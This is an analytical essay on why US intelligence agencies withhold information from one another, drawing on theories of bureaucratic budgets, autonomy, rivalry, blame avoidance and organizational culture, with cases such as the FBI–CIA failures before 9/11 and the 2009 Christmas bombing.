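Congress knows much more about intelligence spending than the public does, because its intelligence committees receive classified books that explain and justify each part of the national intelligence program. For 2026, Congress gave that program $3.8 billion less than the administration requested, and the military intelligence program $2.7 billion less. These cuts suggest that Congress does not simply fund whatever the agencies request, although officials who expect a cut may ask for more than they need.

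### Officials who would rather have a better job

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, argued that theories like Niskanen's are vague about what officials gain from a larger budget. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), he pointed out that Niskanen uses the word "budget" in more than one sense. An agency's core budget covers its own running costs, such as salaries and offices. Its bureau budget adds what it pays directly to firms and individuals outside government. Its program budget adds money that it passes on to other public bodies. Niskanen mostly explains officials' conduct by the bureau budget, but explains the growth of government by the program budget. The two can differ widely, and the head of an agency that passes nearly all its money to other bodies may gain little from an increase except more paperwork.

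Dunleavy also treats a budget campaign as a problem of collective action. An official who lobbies for more money puts in the time and effort whether or not the money comes, and one person's lobbying may make little difference. If success would be worth U to the official, and lobbying raises the chance of success by p, lobbying makes sense only when pU is greater than the value of that time and effort. Junior officials have a small p, while senior ones have a larger p but may already have the pay and rank that a bigger budget could bring.

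In a 1991 book, Dunleavy proposed that senior officials instead practice "bureau-shaping." They want interesting work, high status and closeness to power, so they try to turn their organizations into small, elite units that advise ministers. They will accept cuts, and even give away whole divisions, to get rid of routine management. In an intelligence agency, such an official would give up a payroll office more readily than a seat at the president's briefing. The official would also have a motive for hoarding information that is unrelated to the budget, because advisers are easy to replace if everyone else knows what they know.

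The evidence against simple budget maximization is fairly strong, though none of it concerns intelligence agencies. In *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies* (1981), McGuire presented the first direct tests of Niskanen's model. The model implies that demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that total spending rises when the cost of a unit falls, because a bureau expands until its money runs out. In the first example, if c falls from 20 to 10, output rises from 40 to 45 units and the budget grows from 2,400 to 2,475. The model also limits how strongly a bureau's demand for labor can respond to wages. McGuire compared both predictions with existing studies of government activity and found support for neither.

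In *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), Julie Dolan compared the spending priorities of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of US career officials, with those of the public. The executives wanted less spending than the public in most broad categories, even in areas their own departments handled. This is evidence against the idea that high office makes people want a larger government. It is weaker evidence about rivalry between agencies, because an executive can favor less total spending and still fight for a larger share of it.

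Evidence for Dunleavy's alternative is mixed. For *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed 77 current and retired senior civil servants from four British departments to find out who had promoted the Next Steps reforms, which from 1988 moved much of the government's routine work into separate agencies. If Dunleavy was right, senior officials should have welcomed the reforms and ended up with less management to do. But Marsh and colleagues found that politicians had driven the reforms, that some officials enjoyed management, and that senior officials had more of it afterward. The interviewees may have misremembered or flattered their own motives, and the sample deliberately included people at the very top. Despite these findings, Marsh and colleagues thought the model was a considerable advance on budget maximization.

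### Autonomy before growth

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist who studied the FBI and federal narcotics agents in the 1970s, thought agencies value autonomy more than growth. In an essay that Sales cites, he called them "more risk averse than imperialistic," which is nearly the opposite of Allison's remark about vigorous organizations. Wilson considered an agency autonomous when it had few rivals, few political constraints and a widely shared understanding of its central tasks. He thought an official would rather have a small jurisdiction to himself than compete for a large one.

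The standard example is the FBI, which for years under its longtime director J. Edgar Hoover resisted calls from Congress to take on narcotics investigations. The bureau preferred to solve kidnappings, at which it had a good record, and feared that the drug problem would prove intractable and damage its reputation for competence. An agency that wanted only a larger budget should have welcomed the drug work. Sales gives a similar example from the Army Corps of Engineers, which for years declined to extend environmental protection to wetlands despite fairly clear signals from Congress. The Corps thought of itself as the overseer of the nation's navigable waterways and had little expertise in ecology.

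Niskanen's theory could still hold if Hoover was protecting the FBI's future budgets by protecting its reputation, but this defense makes the theory much harder to refute, since almost any refusal might help a budget in the long run. The autonomy explanation is also hard to refute, because Sales uses it to explain both the Corps's refusal of new powers and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to claim power over tobacco. A theory that covers both claims and refusals is useful only if an analyst can identify an agency's central task beforehand and then predict which new work it will accept. The FBI case meets this condition reasonably well, because the bureau was already known for catching kidnappers.

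Autonomy also explains much of the interest agencies have in money. In Sales's view, they seek larger budgets when the money helps them pursue their own priorities and resist them when the money comes with unwelcome duties. He therefore describes intelligence agencies as maximizing autonomy and influence rather than budgets. Influence here means an agency's ability to shape the decisions of the senior officials who read its intelligence.

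### When an exchange benefits both and one refuses

Sales compares an intelligence agency to a company that buys raw material, turns it into a product and sells it. Its main customers are the president and the senior officials around him. They reward the agency with future budgets and prestige, which makes them more likely to listen next time and helps the agency keep rivals off its turf. These rewards arrive over months or years, and nobody can trace them to a single report.

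Sales argues that influence is zero-sum, or nearly so, because a president who listens more to the CIA listens less to the FBI. An agency will therefore agree to an exchange only if it expects to gain more than its rival. Two companies, by contrast, will normally trade if each expects to profit, even if one will profit more than the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that swapping reports would improve the CIA's work by 5 units and the FBI's by 7. Two companies would accept such a swap because it would create 12 units of value in total. But the CIA refuses because it would fall 2 units behind the FBI.

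Taken literally, the rule forbids nearly all exchanges. If the CIA agrees only when it gains more than the FBI, and the FBI only when it gains more than the CIA, they can never both agree to the same deal unless at least one of them has misjudged it. Yet agencies do exchange information, so the exceptions must be substantial. Sales mentions a possible swap of the Department of Homeland Security's records of travelers at the border for the State Department's records of visa applicants.

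A simple extension, which is not in Sales's article, shows how much. Let each agency subtract from its own gain a fraction λ of its rival's gain. When λ is 0, the agency doesn't care how its rival does. When λ is 1, influence is strictly zero-sum. The swap is then worth

- 5 − 7λ to the CIA
- 7 − 5λ to the FBI

The FBI accepts for any λ up to 1. The CIA accepts only if λ is below 5/7, or about 0.71, so both agree only below that value. The limit is always the smaller gain divided by the larger, so even fairly strong rivals can agree to a trade that benefits them about equally. If the swap were worth 6 to one agency and 7 to the other, they could agree up to a λ of about 0.86, but if it were worth 1 and 7, they could agree only below about 0.14.

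Bargaining can sometimes make an unequal swap acceptable to both agencies. When λ is 0.8, the original deal is worth −0.6 to the CIA and 3 to the FBI. If the FBI adds another report worth 1 to the CIA, the deal becomes worth 0.4 to the CIA and 2.2 to the FBI, so both accept. When λ is 1, no addition can make the deal worthwhile for both, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

An agency gets nothing in return for simply passing another agency a warning, such as the warning about al-Mihdhar's visa. In this calculation, any rivalry (λ above 0) is enough to keep the agency from sending it, unless its own wish to prevent an attack outweighs the rivalry.

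λ should be higher between agencies that do similar work. Sales expects more worry about lost credit between the FBI and the NSA, both of which intercept communications, than between more distant rivals. It should also depend on the president. If better intelligence makes him pay more attention to all his agencies and less to television or his friends, then the CIA and the FBI can both gain influence, and the zero-sum assumption fails.

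### Bargaining over reports that nobody has seen

The CIA would not know that the swap was worth 5 to one side and 7 to the other. It knows fairly well what its information contributes to its own work, but it does not know what the FBI has to offer, and it cannot tell how valuable its reports would be when combined with FBI files it has never seen. The FBI has the same problem with the CIA's information. Sales thinks that agencies usually assume their rival might gain more and so decline the swap, partly because taking risks is bad for individual careers.

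Ordinary buyers deal with such doubts by inspecting the goods. An agency cannot easily inspect a secret report before trading for it, because reading the report gives the agency most of what it was bargaining for. When agencies are strict rivals, the FBI's eagerness for a swap can also give the CIA a reason to refuse, because the CIA may reasonably suspect that the FBI has noticed something valuable in it.

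Competition for space in the President's Daily Brief comes closest to a zero-sum contest, because the brief has room for only a few items. When Sales was writing in 2010, the director of national intelligence gave this digest of intelligence to the president every morning. Analysts regarded getting a report into it as a crowning achievement, and according to Sales, agencies tried to get in as many of their own items as possible and crowd out their rivals'. The competition also affected how analysts wrote, since items with gripping headlines did best and careful qualifications made a headline less gripping.

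The claim about crowding out is weaker than the claim about analysts' ambitions, because Sales supports it with a source that he cites only for comparison. His other evidence that agencies pursue influence is that they sometimes tell officials what those officials already believe, as some think happened before the 2003 Iraq war. This fits awkwardly with his definition, under which an agency has influence when officials choose something they would not otherwise have chosen. He acknowledges that influence is measured differently in such cases.

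### Information as a trade secret

Sales compares an intelligence report to a trade secret, because both lose value to their owner when shared. Kentucky Fried Chicken's blend of herbs and spices is valuable to the company because competitors don't know it. If the company published the recipe, competitors could use it to improve their own chicken for free. Similarly, if the FBI gives the CIA a report, the CIA can combine it with its own information and write a better assessment than the FBI could. The president may then credit the CIA, although the FBI collected the information in the report. Agencies can sometimes reduce the loss by sharing with one recipient on condition that it tells nobody else, as a company may do when it licenses a secret process.

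Sales notes that a company loses a legal right when it publishes its recipe, whereas an agency that shares a report keeps every right it had over it and loses only the advantage of being the sole holder. More important for the public, a warning about a terrorist is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and it may be worthless within a week, while a fried-chicken recipe remains just as useful to its owner if it stays in a safe.

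He applies the analogy to the Department of Homeland Security, which obtained an exemption from a 2008 presidential order meant to make agencies share more sensitive but unclassified information. The exemption covered data on weak points at chemical plants and similar sites. If only one department has the data, only that department can write the threat assessment. But companies supplied much of this information voluntarily, and might have stopped if they thought it could reach their competitors. Sales mentions both motives, and the exemption is consistent with either.

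Agencies can avoid such contests by dividing responsibilities among themselves. Sales compares these arrangements to a cartel, in which companies agree to stay out of one another's territory. He thinks a cartel of agencies is easier to maintain than one of companies. No newcomer can enter without an act of Congress, and an agency cannot secretly undercut the others on price because it does not set the price. Agencies can also easily detect intrusions into their territory. The NSA, for instance, detected an FBI plan to build its own antennas for intercepting al Qaeda's satellite phone calls. The NSA had earlier been reluctant to give the FBI transcripts of intercepted international calls, and Sales suggests it may have wanted to remain the main source of intelligence from such calls. If so, its reluctance gave the FBI a reason to spend money duplicating the NSA's collection.

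### Keeping rivals out of an operation

An agency may also withhold information that would earn it no credit, because a rival that learns of an operation may try to take it over. Sales imagines an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who is spying for Russia. The CIA would want to leave him in place and use him to feed false information to Moscow. The FBI would want to arrest him, and a public trial would end his usefulness to the CIA. If the FBI discovers him first and tells the CIA, the CIA will demand a say in what happens next, an argument the FBI can avoid by keeping quiet.

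An incident in the Second World War suggests that such fears can be reasonable. On the night of October 21, 1942, officers of the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape that would help the Allies read enemy communications. The FBI found out, and Hoover sent agents to arrest the burglars. The agents arrived with lights flashing and sirens blaring, which ended the operation. Allied troops landed in North Africa less than three weeks later.

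The two motives should lead agencies to withhold information at different times. An agency that wants credit has less reason to hold back a report once its own assessment has reached the president, while one that fears interference has less reason once the arrest or recruitment is over, whether or not anyone has received credit. The FBI's reported dispute with the National Counterterrorism Center seems to stem more from fear of interference.

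In older cases it is often impossible to tell why an agency withheld information. Sales offers several possible reasons why the CIA did not alert the FBI to al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, introducing each with "maybe." The CIA may have feared that the FBI would take over the investigation, that a trial would upset the Saudi officials who had supplied information, or that the FBI would spoil an attempt to recruit the two men as double agents.

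Sales calls the evidence that agencies pursue influence and autonomy "anecdotal," which is fair, because he presents cases without counting the reports that agencies exchanged uneventfully in the same years. Nobody has tested his sharing rule as McGuire tested Niskanen's model. A test would have to compare how often an agency shares equally sensitive reports with close competitors and with distant ones, and the agencies keep the necessary distribution records classified.

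## Career incentives and the avoidance of blame

An analyst or a middle manager usually decides whether to share a report, and that person has a career to protect as well as an agency. Sales argues that an officer who shares information with a rival agency nearly always has more to lose than to gain, even when sharing would serve the public.

Suppose that sharing brings the officer a reward of size R with probability p, and a punishment of size L with probability q. If he cares only about his career, he shares when

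pR > qL

R is usually small. If the other agency achieves a breakthrough with the report, the officer may get its thanks, but government pay depends more on seniority than on performance, and his own managers may resent him for helping a competitor. L can be large, because his managers can blame him personally if someone at the other agency leaks the report, if a foreign spy steals it there, or if a source is lost. They seldom fire an officer, but they can demote him or send him to an unattractive post.

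Suppose an official who shares a report has a 1 in 5 chance of a reward worth 2 and a 1 in 20 chance of a punishment worth 40. The expected reward is 0.4 and the expected punishment is 2, so he keeps the report to himself, although sharing it is four times as likely to help him as to hurt him. To change his mind, his managers would have to raise the reward to more than 10 or cut the chance of punishment to below 1 in 100. His calculation leaves out what the report is worth to the country, or even to his own agency.

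The law can increase L further. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's confidential data without legal authority faces a year in jail and the loss of his job. But it is often unclear who has legal authority to see such data. A Homeland Security official with information about a chemical plant may therefore hesitate to give it to the local police, who would have to respond to an attack there. Sales thinks a clear law could increase sharing even if it prohibited some disclosures, because officials would no longer have to withhold information just because they were unsure whether they could legally share it.

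Sales bases this account on general features of government employment rather than on personnel records, and he allows for exceptions. Officers who run covert operations, for example, may find dangerous work exciting enough to offset the risk to their careers.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

In a broader theory of such behavior, *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) separates two tendencies behind this. People mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and they pay more attention to bad news than good news.

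In this theory, a politician who weighs gains and losses equally will still avoid blame because voters give more weight to losses. Similarly, Sales claims only that the losses intelligence officers face are larger, not that officers fear losses more than other people do. If an officer also counts every loss double, the expected punishment in the example rises from 2 to 4.

Intelligence officers work for politicians who face voters. Nielsen and Moynihan found that performance data made elected officials more willing to assign responsibility to bureaucrats only when the results were poor, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*.

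Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, distinguish what officials do before anything has gone wrong from what they do afterward. For the earlier stage they draw on two kinds of strategy from Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2011). An official using a policy strategy chooses rules and routines that expose him to little blame. An official using an agency strategy moves the responsibility to someone else. ("Agency" here means who is responsible, and has nothing to do with organizations like the CIA.)

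An intelligence officer follows a policy strategy when he sticks to the written procedure, because an inquiry will find it hard to fault him. He also follows one when he joins a consensus, because managers can hardly punish a whole division for the same mistake. Sales knows of no CIA analyst who suffered for sharing the view, before the 2003 war, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An officer follows an agency strategy when he asks a superior or a lawyer to approve the release of a report. If the report leaks, the person who approved it shares the blame. If nobody answers, the report stays unreleased, but the officer can show that he asked.

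Many officers lack the power to use agency strategies, which avoid blame by handing a task to someone else. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that an official needs enough information to foresee the blame and enough formal authority to hand off the task. A junior analyst with neither can still try to avoid blame by following procedure or doing nothing.

Hood's third kind, the presentational strategy, consists of excuses, justifications and other attempts to influence how people see the event. These may work badly for politicians. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. An intelligence officer has less chance of earning the public's respect by accepting blame, because his work is secret and his managers decide what happens to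 him.

### The wall

The best-documented case of such caution is "the wall," which separated the FBI's intelligence investigators from criminal investigators and prosecutors. It began with a legal test in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The act let the government wiretap suspected foreign spies and terrorists on easier terms than applied to ordinary criminal suspects. To stop prosecutors from using this route in ordinary cases, the act required the government to certify that "the purpose" of the wiretap was to obtain foreign intelligence. Over the years, Congress, the executive branch and the courts relaxed the test, so that foreign intelligence only had to be the primary purpose.

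A court cannot observe a wiretap's purpose directly, so Justice Department lawyers treated cooperation between the two kinds of investigator as a sign of it. They reasoned that the more the two worked together, the more a wiretap would look like part of a criminal case, and that keeping them apart would make the department's applications safer.

In 1995 the Justice Department issued two sets of guidelines. The first covered the investigations of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and the department acknowledged that these restrictions went "beyond what is legally required." The second covered all its intelligence investigations. Prosecutors could no longer instruct the FBI on running or expanding an intelligence wiretap, and both sides had to avoid even the appearance that prosecutors were directing the case.

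The guidelines also required the FBI to tell prosecutors whenever an intelligence wiretap revealed signs of a significant federal crime. But the FBI had to send the information through a separate Justice Department office, one piece at a time, and the criminal side could not start the process by asking. Contact between the two sides declined after 1995, and what remained often came too late to be useful.

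FBI officers thus had a duty both to share information and to keep their distance, but sharing was riskier for their careers. An FBI supervisor warned in the 1990s that it could be a "career stopper," while a failure to share might never come to light. Officials came to treat the guidelines as a ban on nearly all exchange between the two sides. The warning could have this effect even if it exaggerated the danger, because officials respond to the threat they perceive, as Hinterleitner and Sager note.

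In late August 2001 Dina Corsi, an intelligence official at FBI headquarters, emailed colleagues asking them to find out whether Khalid al-Mihdhar was still in the United States. She mistakenly copied Steve Bongardt, who was working on a criminal investigation of al Qaeda. When he called to ask for more information, she refused and told him to delete the message. He wrote back that "someday somebody will die." The 9/11 Commission later found that the rules did not prevent Bongardt from joining the search. Sales adds that nobody seems to have rewarded Bongardt for being right.

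Fear for careers explains only part of the wall. The department's leaders also worried that the court would start rejecting applications, which would have damaged their own work against terrorism. This concern was reasonable and could account for guidelines stricter than the law. Officers' fear for their careers better explains why they then withheld more than the guidelines required.

After the September 11 attacks, Congress changed "the purpose" to "a significant purpose," and an appeals court upheld the change in 2002.

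### When withholding becomes the risk

The attacks also drew attention to the opposite mistake. Let h be the chance that someone later blames an officer for withholding a report, and W the size of the punishment. He now shares when

pR + hW > qL

In the earlier example, if h is 1 in 20 and W is 60, the left side rises from 0.4 to 3.4. The right side is still 2, so the officer shares the report.

The officer will also share reports that are nearly worthless. Suppose he has a rumor with no source to protect. He loses almost nothing by passing it on, and there is a tiny chance it will matter, so he sends it to everyone. If 100 analysts each spend five minutes on it, they lose more than eight hours in total. The officer has protected himself and left others worse off, much as he did when he withheld the useful report.

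A failed bombing on December 25, 2009, showed that agencies can share information and still fail to stop an attacker. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. They did not detonate properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The month before, his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria that his son had fallen in with extremists. The embassy passed on the warning, and officials put Abdulmutallab in the government's main database of suspected terrorists but not on the no-fly list. The agencies also had separate reports that al Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack.

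According to the White House's summary of its review, published in January 2010, analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had access to the information they needed but never put it together. The clues were fragments scattered through a large volume of other data. President Barack Obama ordered the agencies to make specific people responsible for pursuing leads on the most serious threats.

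The Senate intelligence committee's report that May was less favorable about how well the agencies had shared information. It listed fourteen points of failure, including important reports that the CIA did not distribute until after the attempt and others that FBI analysts could not open. Analysts therefore faced both the older problem of missing reports and the newer one of too many. The case is weak evidence that officers were sending everything to protect themselves, because the agencies were also collecting far more than before 2001, which alone could have overwhelmed the analysts.

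### Changing the rewards

Before September 11, according to Zegart, intelligence officers advanced by staying inside their own agencies. In the 2004 law that created ODNI, Congress tried to change this by making service outside an officer's home agency a condition of promotion to some senior posts. It borrowed the idea, known as joint duty, from a 1986 law on the armed forces. The requirement gives ambitious officers a reason to learn how another agency works and to make friends there.

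But joint duty does not directly reward anyone for sharing a report. An officer on a temporary assignment may depend on his home agency for his next promotion, and so may still put its interests first. Putting people in the same office also does not guarantee that information reaches the other agency. The FBI had officers inside the CIA's Counterterrorist Center in January 2000, and the message about al-Mihdhar was still not sent.

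The government also tried to reward cooperation directly. In 2005 President George W. Bush directed agencies to develop performance measures for information sharing, and in 2008 new appraisal rules for civilian intelligence staff made collaboration one of the qualities managers rate.

The early results were discouraging. ODNI's inspector general found that agencies were still protecting their turf, with "few, if any, consequences for failure to collaborate," according to a 2009 news report that Sales cites. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Intelligence Community Personnel* that joint duty still needed a strategic approach and training requirements. Neither finding shows whether officers shared more after serving in another agency. Comparing them with officers who had not done so could mislead, because agencies might send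 their most cooperative people. Officers from other agencies also serve at ODNI, so its staff cuts since 2025 may have left fewer joint duty posts.

Sales proposes stronger incentives to share information. A central official could pay cash awards for exemplary sharing, though the awards would have to be large enough to offset the risk to the recipient's career. Managers could also judge analysts partly by how often colleagues at other agencies cite their work, as universities do with professors. An analyst would then want others to know that his reports exist. But citation counts would favor widely covered subjects. A report on one suspect's travel plans might prevent an attack without ever being cited, and an analyst could raise his count by sending his work to people who do not need it.

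### The last scandal and the next attack

In the mid-1970s a Senate investigation led by Frank Church accused the CIA of spying on American dissidents and opening private mail, among other abuses. The agency lost funding and influence, and Congress tightened the legal limits on it. Officials learned to fear going too far, but after 2001 they had reason to fear doing too little, at least until large leaks in the following decade made wide sharing look dangerous again. Sales quotes Jack Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, who describes "cycles of timidity and aggression" in the national security agencies.

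The threat itself can affect the cycle. In the summer of 2001, before the attacks and the inquiries, the CIA began sharing more with FBI intelligence analysts as warnings multiplied. Sales suggests that officials were more afraid than usual of failing to stop an attack. Yet Corsi turned Bongardt away at the end of that same summer, under rules that came from older worries about government surveillance.

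Even a disaster may change an individual officer's incentives less than the public expects. The CIA lost authority and standing after September 11, but that loss was spread across thousands of employees, whereas an officer who shares the wrong report can lose his career alone, whoever the enemy is. Whether this personal risk leads officers to withhold a report or send it to everyone depends mainly on which mistake people were punished for after the last scandal, although fear of an imminent attack can temporarily change what they do.

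## Agency culture and neglected tasks

Officers withhold some reports because they fear blame, but they fail to pass on others because they don't see sending them as part of the job. Wilson (1989), in *Bureaucracy*, traces such attitudes to the daily work of an agency's staff. He defines an organization's culture as its lasting way of thinking about its central tasks and about how its members should treat one another.

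Official goals are usually too vague for employees to act on. In a review of the book, the blogger davekasten gives the example of promoting the "long-range security and well-being of the United States." New employees instead do what their immediate situation requires, what they learned in earlier jobs and what their colleagues expect. One kind of work becomes the critical task, because doing it well solves the agency's most pressing problem. People who are good at it win promotion, their prestige attracts recruits who want to do the same work, and those recruits later train others.

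Work that doesn't fit an agency's culture gets less money, talent and attention. One of Wilson's cases is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer run largely by engineers. Reason's *Getting Down to Details* calls its environmental record "dismal."

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, had proposed a similar idea in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). An agency's "organizational essence" is its dominant group's view of what the agency's missions and capabilities should be. Halperin expected that group to fight hardest for work it considers essential and to be fairly indifferent to the rest. For example, the combat pilots who led the US Air Force gave low priority to transporting Army troops.

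Halperin also considers who has power within an agency. An agency may contain several cultures, but only some of its members decide which work is important. If a low-status group is responsible for passing information to outsiders, that work is likely to be neglected even when nobody objects to it.

### Cases before intelligence at the FBI

For *Spying Blind*, Zegart interviewed 75 current and former officials, all but five of them anonymously. Many described the FBI as a place where agents made arrests and everyone else helped. According to an old bureau joke, the FBI had only two kinds of people, "agents and furniture."

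J. Edgar Hoover had judged field offices by countable results such as arrests and convictions. Decades later, new agents still spent only 28 of their 680 hours of training on terrorism and foreign spies. Analysts, whose job was to find patterns across cases, sometimes had to answer phones and empty the trash, and personnel rules barred them from senior posts. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, field offices diverted extra counterterrorism money to violent crime, drugs and other traditional work, according to an independent review that Zegart cites.

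FBI agents treated information as the property of whoever ran the case, and they rarely shared it even within their own squad. One official summed up the prevailing attitude as "real men don't type," and some agents kept files in shoe boxes. In September 2001, half of the bureau's records, about six billion pages, existed only on paper.

FBI agents had a better reason than pride to avoid typing. The bureau's case system needed twelve commands to store one document, and it could search for "flight" or "schools" but not for "flight schools." Agents who were merely busy would have kept their notes on paper, as would those who were proud of never typing. Agents relied mainly on personal contacts to learn what their colleagues knew. Culture may explain why the bureau's leaders put up with the system, since Louis Freeh, the director until that summer, had the computer removed from his office because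 he never used it. But Congress had also refused for several years to pay for a replacement because it doubted that the FBI could manage the project.

On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, sent headquarters a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He asked headquarters to discuss this with other intelligence agencies. An analyst forwarded the memo to the FBI's Portland office, where it might help with a criminal case, but nobody sent it to the CIA. The FBI's own acting director did not hear of it until after the attacks either, so rivalry between the agencies is probably not the whole explanation. The analyst seems to have seen the memo's value to a prosecution more readily than its value as a warning.

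The FBI's search for al-Mihdhar that August shows the same ranking of tasks. The headquarters analyst who requested it was worried enough to telephone New York before finishing the paperwork, something she had never done. She still marked the search "routine," the lowest priority, and later told investigators that it was "no bigger" than any other intelligence investigation. The New York office gave it to an agent who had just finished his first year at the bureau. Until that summer, all but one of the agents on the office's bin Laden squad had worked on criminal cases about past attacks, and the one who had not called himself the squad's "leper."

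Zegart also counted the Presidential Rank Awards, a high civil service honor, that FBI officials won from 1992 to 2001.

| Period | Criminal work | Counterterrorism and counterintelligence | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 27 | 5 | 11 | 43 |
| 1997–2001 | 27 | 9 | 13 | 49 |
| Whole decade | 54 | 14 | 24 | 92 |

She takes the count as a sign of what the bureau valued, but it may only reflect the work the bureau did. Of the 68 awards in the first two categories, 79 percent were for criminal work. In the last years before the attacks, 76 percent of field agents were working on criminal cases unrelated to terrorism, so the awards roughly matched the staffing. The kind of counterterrorism and counterintelligence work that won awards is more revealing. Four of the five such awards in the first period recognized prevention, but only two of the nine in the second did, even though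 the FBI's leaders had by then begun to call for more of it. These numbers are so small that one or two different choices would change them substantially.

### Sources before readers at the CIA

The most prestigious work at the CIA was recruiting foreigners to spy. The Directorate of Operations did this work, and its officers took the word "cowboy" as a compliment. Analysts worked in a separate directorate in the same building. Performance reviews in both directorates favored things managers could count, such as spies recruited or reports written.

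Officers who recruit foreign officials as spies ask them to risk their lives, so the directorate naturally treated protecting sources as one of its most important duties. It followed the principle of "need to know," which holds that people should see only the secrets their work requires. One CIA official told Zegart that this was the most deeply held principle in intelligence.

CIA officers withheld information even from close colleagues. In 1986 the agency opened its Counterterrorist Center so that the people who collected intelligence would work beside the people who analyzed it. Officers from the Directorate of Operations asked for additional safes and procedures to keep their information from the center's analysts, who held the same level of clearance. Every additional reader adds some risk to a source, but the CIA had brought these analysts in to use the reports.

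Jobs that involved little recruiting had less appeal. In 1996, when the CIA created a headquarters unit to track bin Laden, nobody in the Directorate of Operations wanted to run it, and much of its staff was junior.

Officers also failed to ask for information. During the Malaysia meeting in January 2000, nobody at the CIA asked the NSA to check its database, which would have supplied al-Hazmi's full name. The State Department's records would then have shown that he also held an American visa. Competition for credit doesn't explain this well, because an agency that wants to outdo its rivals should be eager to learn what they know. A request might have revealed the CIA's interest in the men, but the CIA had already told the director of the FBI about the operation. Zegart argues that officers didn't ask because they were used to working with the CIA's own information and didn't think of the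 other agencies as part of their team.

Officials could be intensely loyal to their own agencies. When George Tenet introduced a common security badge for all the intelligence agencies, an NSA official superglued the laminate back onto his old green one and kept using it until guards stopped him in the lobby. "I work for NSA, not the Community," he explained. In the 1990s the CIA and the FBI began exchanging senior counterterrorism officials, and people in both agencies called this the "hostage exchange program." One FBI agent went to the CIA only when ordered, because he neither liked nor trusted the people there. He later supported closer cooperation.

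Zegart collected these stories after a disaster, when her interviewees had reason to look for long-standing problems. Those who agreed to talk may also have been unusually frustrated with their agencies. But the evidence on training hours, personnel rules and paper files does not depend on memory.

### Two studies from the inside

Two researchers studied the agencies as anthropologists or sociologists might study a village. Johnston's *Analytic Culture in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2005) covers how analysts work and why they make mistakes. He used interviews, focus groups and direct observation, sometimes while doing the work himself.

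According to the book's foreword, agencies knew little about one another's methods of analysis, and analysts learned mostly on the job. This suggests one way a culture could survive from one generation to the next, since newcomers who learn the trade from colleagues at neighboring desks will probably also learn which agencies those colleagues trust. The foreword recommends that analysts move between agencies, which would give them a wider range of teachers and people to call at other agencies.

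The sociologist Bridget Nolan studied the problem from inside the National Counterterrorism Center. She worked there full time as an analyst from January 2010 to January 2011 while observing her colleagues and interviewing 20 of them, according to Kelley's *CIA Analyst Details The Fundamental Paradox Of The 'War On Terror'*. She was a CIA employee, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The CIA's publications-review board raised security objections, and she eventually resigned so that she could publish her dissertation in 2013.

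The center was supposed to bring the agencies' information together, but the analysts' home agencies had more influence over them than it did, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the dissertation. Nolan concluded that what makes an agency strong also makes it bad at sharing. The CIA builds loyalty by teaching its employees that they are the best, partly by dwelling on other agencies' weaknesses. Analysts complained that the CIA restricted the center's access to CIA information and then criticized the center for inferior work. One analyst thought the CIA and the FBI had grown closer because of their "mutual hatred" for the center.

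Humor helped newcomers fit in and relieved some of the tension. But sharing an office did not guarantee trust. One analyst said that "information sharing is when YOU give ME your data." Another told Nolan that a colleague had moved the analyst's paper into a compartment, a closed list of readers that excluded her, and had continued working on it alone.

Nolan saw things an outsider could not have seen, but she studied one center for one year. She arrived within weeks of the failed Christmas bombing of 2009, when the center and the CIA both faced criticism for missing the plot, so relations may have been worse than usual. The story of the stolen paper also reflects ambition as much as culture, since the colleague stood to gain credit.

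### Separating culture from incentives

It is easy to attribute an agency's behavior to its culture after the fact. But if the only evidence that the FBI has contempt for analysis is that it neglects analysis, then explaining the neglect by the contempt is circular. As with the autonomy explanation, an investigator can avoid this problem by first identifying the agency's central task from how front-line staff spend their days.

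Incentives may still explain the same facts. An ambitious FBI agent with no attachment to the bureau's traditions would have chosen criminal cases because they led to promotion. Zegart lists culture, incentives and structure as separate causes, but the categories overlap. She discusses the saying about real men and typing under culture but puts it under incentives in a summary diagram. Wilson does not try to isolate a single cause. According to a Law & Liberty essay on his book, his officials care about budgets, jurisdiction and private benefits, but their peers and past experience also shape them.

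If managers change the rewards but keep the staff, the incentive explanation predicts that behavior will change as soon as officers believe in the new rewards, while the cultural explanation predicts slower change as new people replace old ones. If 5 percent of the staff left each year, regardless of seniority, about 60 percent of the original staff would still be there after ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

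After September 11, the FBI's new director, Robert Mueller, made counterterrorism the top priority. A year later his deputy wrote that he was "amazed and astounded" that some field offices were still not complying. In 2004 an FBI field office found that analysts were still doing clerical work. The delay fits the cultural explanation but is only a partial test of it, because Mueller's order did not by itself reward field offices for complying, and their heads still had local bank robberies to solve.

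Nolan's center offers another possible test, because people from different agencies worked there on the same subject. Most comparisons between them would not separate culture from career incentives, since an analyst on loan from the CIA was trained there and also depends on CIA managers for his next promotion. It would be better to compare the center's permanent employees who came from the CIA with those who did not. If both groups had the same managers and career prospects but the former CIA officers still shared less, culture would be the more likely cause.

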